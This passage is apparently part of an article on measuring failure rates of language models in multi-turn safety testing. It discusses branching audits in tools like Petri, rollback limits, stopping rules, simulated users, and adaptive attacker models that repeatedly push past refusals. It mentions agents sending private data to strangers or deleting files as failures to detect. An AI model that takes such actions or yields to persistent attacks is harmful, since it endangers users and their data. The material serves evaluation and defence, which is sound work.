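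Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repair, medical document search and following instructions. In the first two, its bounds held for close to the targeted 90% of tasks. The uncorrected predictions held for too few tasks, while a simpler correction gave bounds higher than necessary. The guarantee is an average over the stream of tasks, so it doesn't apply to any particular type of task. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

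These experiments measured successful tasks, but Lotan and colleagues suggest also using the method for unsafe behaviour. That would be difficult with a mostly safe model. If more than 10% of conversations never fail, no finite upper bound on the time to failure can hold for 90% of all conversations. A safety tester would more often want a lower bound, such as the one Davidov and colleagues calculate for repeated runs.

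### Returning to an earlier point

A tester can also save a conversation at an interesting moment and continue it several times from there. In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, an auditor model tests another model and can undo turns or restart with different standing instructions. The instructions for one test scenario told the auditor to retry freely whenever the tested model declined.

This finds failures efficiently but, like any method that allows retries, is a poor measure of how often a single attempt fails. The tester also has to decide which branch to score. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) avoided this choice by removing the undo and restart tools, and reworded the scenario to ask for persistence instead.

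Branching can still measure a failure rate if the tester keeps track of how often conversations reach the branching point. Suppose 1 in 50 conversations reaches a warning sign, such as a partial concession, and 1 in 20 of those goes on to fail. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. A tester who starts 1,000 conversations will see about 20 warning signs. Continuing each of these 20 times gives about 20 failures in 400 continuations, and the estimate is

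(20/1,000) · (20/400) = 1/1,000

If every warning sign carries the same risk, the standard error is about 31% of the estimate. Getting the same precision without branching would take about 10,000 full conversations. Branching comes closer than anything else a tester can do with unstable behaviour to the saving that quiescence search offers. But the estimate leaves out failures that come without a warning sign, so the tester should also continue some conversations that show none.

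Undoing a turn is harder when an agent has acted on its surroundings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting turns from the prompt does not reverse changes to files or requests sent to other computers. The server running the model can also retain stored calculations from an abandoned branch. In 25 of 63 cases, these changed a later decision even though the deleted text was no longer in the prompt, so branches affected in this way are not independent samples.

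*Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed provided any way to roll back an agent's state. Some effects, such as a payment, can't be undone from within the system. A tester who wants clean branches therefore needs to copy the whole test environment before each one and restore it afterwards.

### When a conversation is quiet

Captures in chess eventually run out, but a user can always send another message, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop. The tester could treat a conversation as quiet when the agent completes its task, keeps refusing after follow-up questions, or takes an irreversible action.

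Software can often check whether a task is complete, but it has to check the current state. *PartHackBench* (2026) included 14 cases in which an agent lost progress it had made. Scorers that credited the best state reached so far missed all 14, while checks of the current state caught them all. A safety judge also needs the history, because an agent can complete a task unsafely and later improvement doesn't remove earlier harm. *TAF-MED* counts a conversation as unsafe even if the model corrects itself, since the user has already received the advice.

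The clearest point to stop a run is after irreversible harm. Once an agent has sent private data to a stranger or deleted the only copy of a file, no later step can turn the run into a pass. Software can detect these actions if the tester lists them in advance and records everything that leaves the sandbox. However, an agent that hasn't yet taken such an action may still do so later in the run.

A refusal is the hardest response to settle, because the tester can check it only against the follow-up messages they try. *TAF-MED* shows how often a safe first response is followed by an unsafe one. A tester who stops after three refusals in a row can measure how often the conversation would have failed later. If they continue a random 300 of the stopped conversations to turn 20 and none fails, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate after stopping, for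 that kind of user and that many turns.

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is about answering questions, divides the permitted error rate among the turns to allow for repeated checks. For example, a tester who accepts a 5% chance of error over five turns could allow 1% on each.

A simulated user, often another language model, usually writes the follow-up messages. Its replies are random, so the extension is random too. The measured failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the simulated user, as in Asif and colleagues' tests of agents. Minimax assumes the opponent's best reply at every turn, but a simulated user gives only one of many possible replies, which may not be a good one.

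A tester can remove the randomness in a simulated user's messages by writing them in advance, but a fixed message may make no sense after an unexpected answer. Running more conversations with the same simulator reduces the chance error but doesn't make the simulator more like real users. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

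Statistical guarantees can allow for users who adapt during a conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for halting conversations before an attack succeeds, lets turns depend on one another. It assumes only that whole conversations are exchangeable, as they would be if attackers were drawn at random from the same pool. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, also bound the chance of a catastrophic response for a stated distribution of conversations. Neither guarantee covers a new group of users who behave differently.
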